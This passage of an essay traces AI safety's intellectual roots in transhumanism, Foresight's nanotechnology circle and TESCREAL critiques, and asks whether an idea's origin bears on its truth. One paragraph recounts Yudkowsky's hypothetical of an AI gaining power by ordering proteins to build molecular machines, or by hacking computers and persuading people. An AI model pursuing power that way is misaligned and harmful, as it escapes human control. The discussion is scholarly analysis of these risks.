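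*"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021), which takes its title from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, draws mainly on American transhumanist texts since the 1960s. Taillandier compares cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence as transhumanist projects and finds three different ideas of how a posthuman future would come about. Her comparison helps to explain why the projects attracted the same people, and it doesn't imply that AI safety grew out of nanotechnology. *Cosmos-Politanism*, by Bell and Taillandier, traces transhumanist visions of world order back to the First World War, so the tradition was already about seventy years old when Foresight joined it.

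Social scientists who study AI safety usually start its history later. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) dates the community to the early 2000s and identifies its founding ideas as effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. The study examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. These are good evidence of how the community sustains itself today, but they can't show much about what happened at a hotel in Palo Alto in 2000. The paper doesn't include Foresight among the sites it studies or the founding ideas it identifies.

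*Ripples on the great sea of life* (Beard and Torres, 2020) divides the study of existential risk into three waves. The first was openly transhumanist, the second grew out of effective altruism, and the third came from contact with other fields such as disaster studies. Foresight's influence belongs in the first wave, where Bostrom's 2002 paper is the documented link.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru go further and trace the motive for building general AI to eugenics, using connections between prominent people, organisations and ideologies. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, presents their 2024 paper as an explanation of why companies want to build general AI at all. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.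 The acronym doesn't include nanotechnology, and Foresight fits in only through its closeness to the Extropians.

Not everyone who was there recognises a single bundle of ideas. R. U. Sirius edited the transhumanist magazine *h+* from 2007 to 2010. In an interview with Torres, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, he said he seldom encountered the view that the worst thing about extinction is the loss of humanity's future potential. We can't tell from one editor's memory how common the view was, but Bostrom had published it years earlier, so a transhumanist could apparently move in these circles without hearing much about it.

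Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at Antwerp, thinks the turn to safety was partly public relations. *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman 2023) cites a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to emphasise safety and fairness to win public support. The dates count against this explanation for Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who were both writing about the dangers of AI by 2001. Gleiberman's observation that transhumanists warned about technologies they also wanted to build is better supported. Foresight is an earlier example of this than Hughes, having done both since 1986.

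Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, covers the whole set of related ideas in *More Everything Forever* (2025), relying on interviews and scientific objections to the technologies. Becker treats Drexler's nanotechnology as background, as one of the wonders that enthusiasts expect superintelligence to deliver.

### Does it matter where the idea came from?

Critics such as Becker and Richard Jones, the physicist who doubted Drexler's designs, think enthusiasts for both nanotechnology and superintelligence worked out what physics might allow and then mistakenly came to expect it soon. Scientists still dispute Drexler's method, and nobody has built an assembler. If the same people used the same reasoning about AI, one might expect the same result.

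Zack Davis, a programmer and blogger, gave the usual reply in an August 2025 email to Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter writing a book about the movement. Metz had compared belief in the Singularity to religion. Davis answered that if an intelligence explosion is going to happen, it will happen regardless of which older stories it resembles. He added that sceptics also make uncertain arguments about the future, so they can't dismiss the other side's case as merely an argument.

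Davis is right that an idea's origin can't make it false. The chemist August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene in a daydream about a snake, and chemists accept the structure because experiments support it. But an idea's origin matters more when there is little other evidence, and for most of this history there were no advanced AI systems to test.

The history is relevant, for example, when an argument about AI depends on an untested assumption from an earlier argument about nanotechnology. In his 2008 chapter on AI, Yudkowsky described an AI that designs proteins, orders them from laboratories by post and uses them to build molecular machines. If Smalley was right that assemblers are impossible, that route to power wouldn't work. An AI could still be dangerous by breaking into computers or persuading people to act for it, since neither requires assemblers. Bareis, Ackerl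 and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, look for such tacit assumptions throughout the literature on existential risk, which is more useful than listing who knew whom.

The origin of a belief also matters when people use the number of believers as evidence. Suppose someone starts with odds of 100 to 1 against a danger, and each expert is twice as likely to warn about it if it is real than if it is not. Ten independent warnings would move the odds to about 10 to 1 in favour. If nine of the experts were repeating the first, the odds would still be 50 to 1 against.

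AI safety has had some of this problem. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers escaped academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes publishing research in a form that outsiders can check, a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone's background. Members of Foresight's circle did disagree with prominent ideas, though. Hanson challenged Vinge's claims about speed in 1998, and Drexler later argued against picturing superintelligence as a single agent.

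A group's history can also suggest what it is likely to overlook. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the TESCREAL lineage to argue that AI safety is badly placed to deal with racism against Black people. It also says that companies' safety frameworks leave such harms out of the rules on when a company must act. Readers can check the second claim by reading the frameworks, and if it is true, the omission is a fault regardless of what the Extropians believed.

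Some of the criticism of the movement's origins is really about its arguments. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply to Torres, describes an objection to Bostrom's claim that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh the certain deaths of many people alive now. The strength of that objection doesn't depend on whether Bostrom knew any Extropians.

AI has also come much closer to Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence than anyone has come to building an assembler. Vinge's forecast period runs to 2030, while Drexler's planning date for nanotechnology passed in 2014. Michael Vassar, the former president of the Singularity Institute, nevertheless told Metz in October 2025 that Yudkowsky's reputation had risen faster than his record of correct predictions. In the same conversation, which Davis transcribed, Vassar called the danger from AI obvious even to children but granted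 that obvious things can be false.

In 2011 Karnofsky complained that the experts best placed to judge these arguments were ignoring them. That is no longer true. Hinton and Bengio take the warnings seriously, though they built their careers on the technology and had good reasons to find the warnings mistaken. Their views are not fully independent evidence, because by 2023 anyone who worried about AI could borrow arguments from Bostrom or Russell. But they could test those arguments against systems they understood, which nobody at Foresight's gatherings in 2000 could do. Many other researchers remain unconvinced, including Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.
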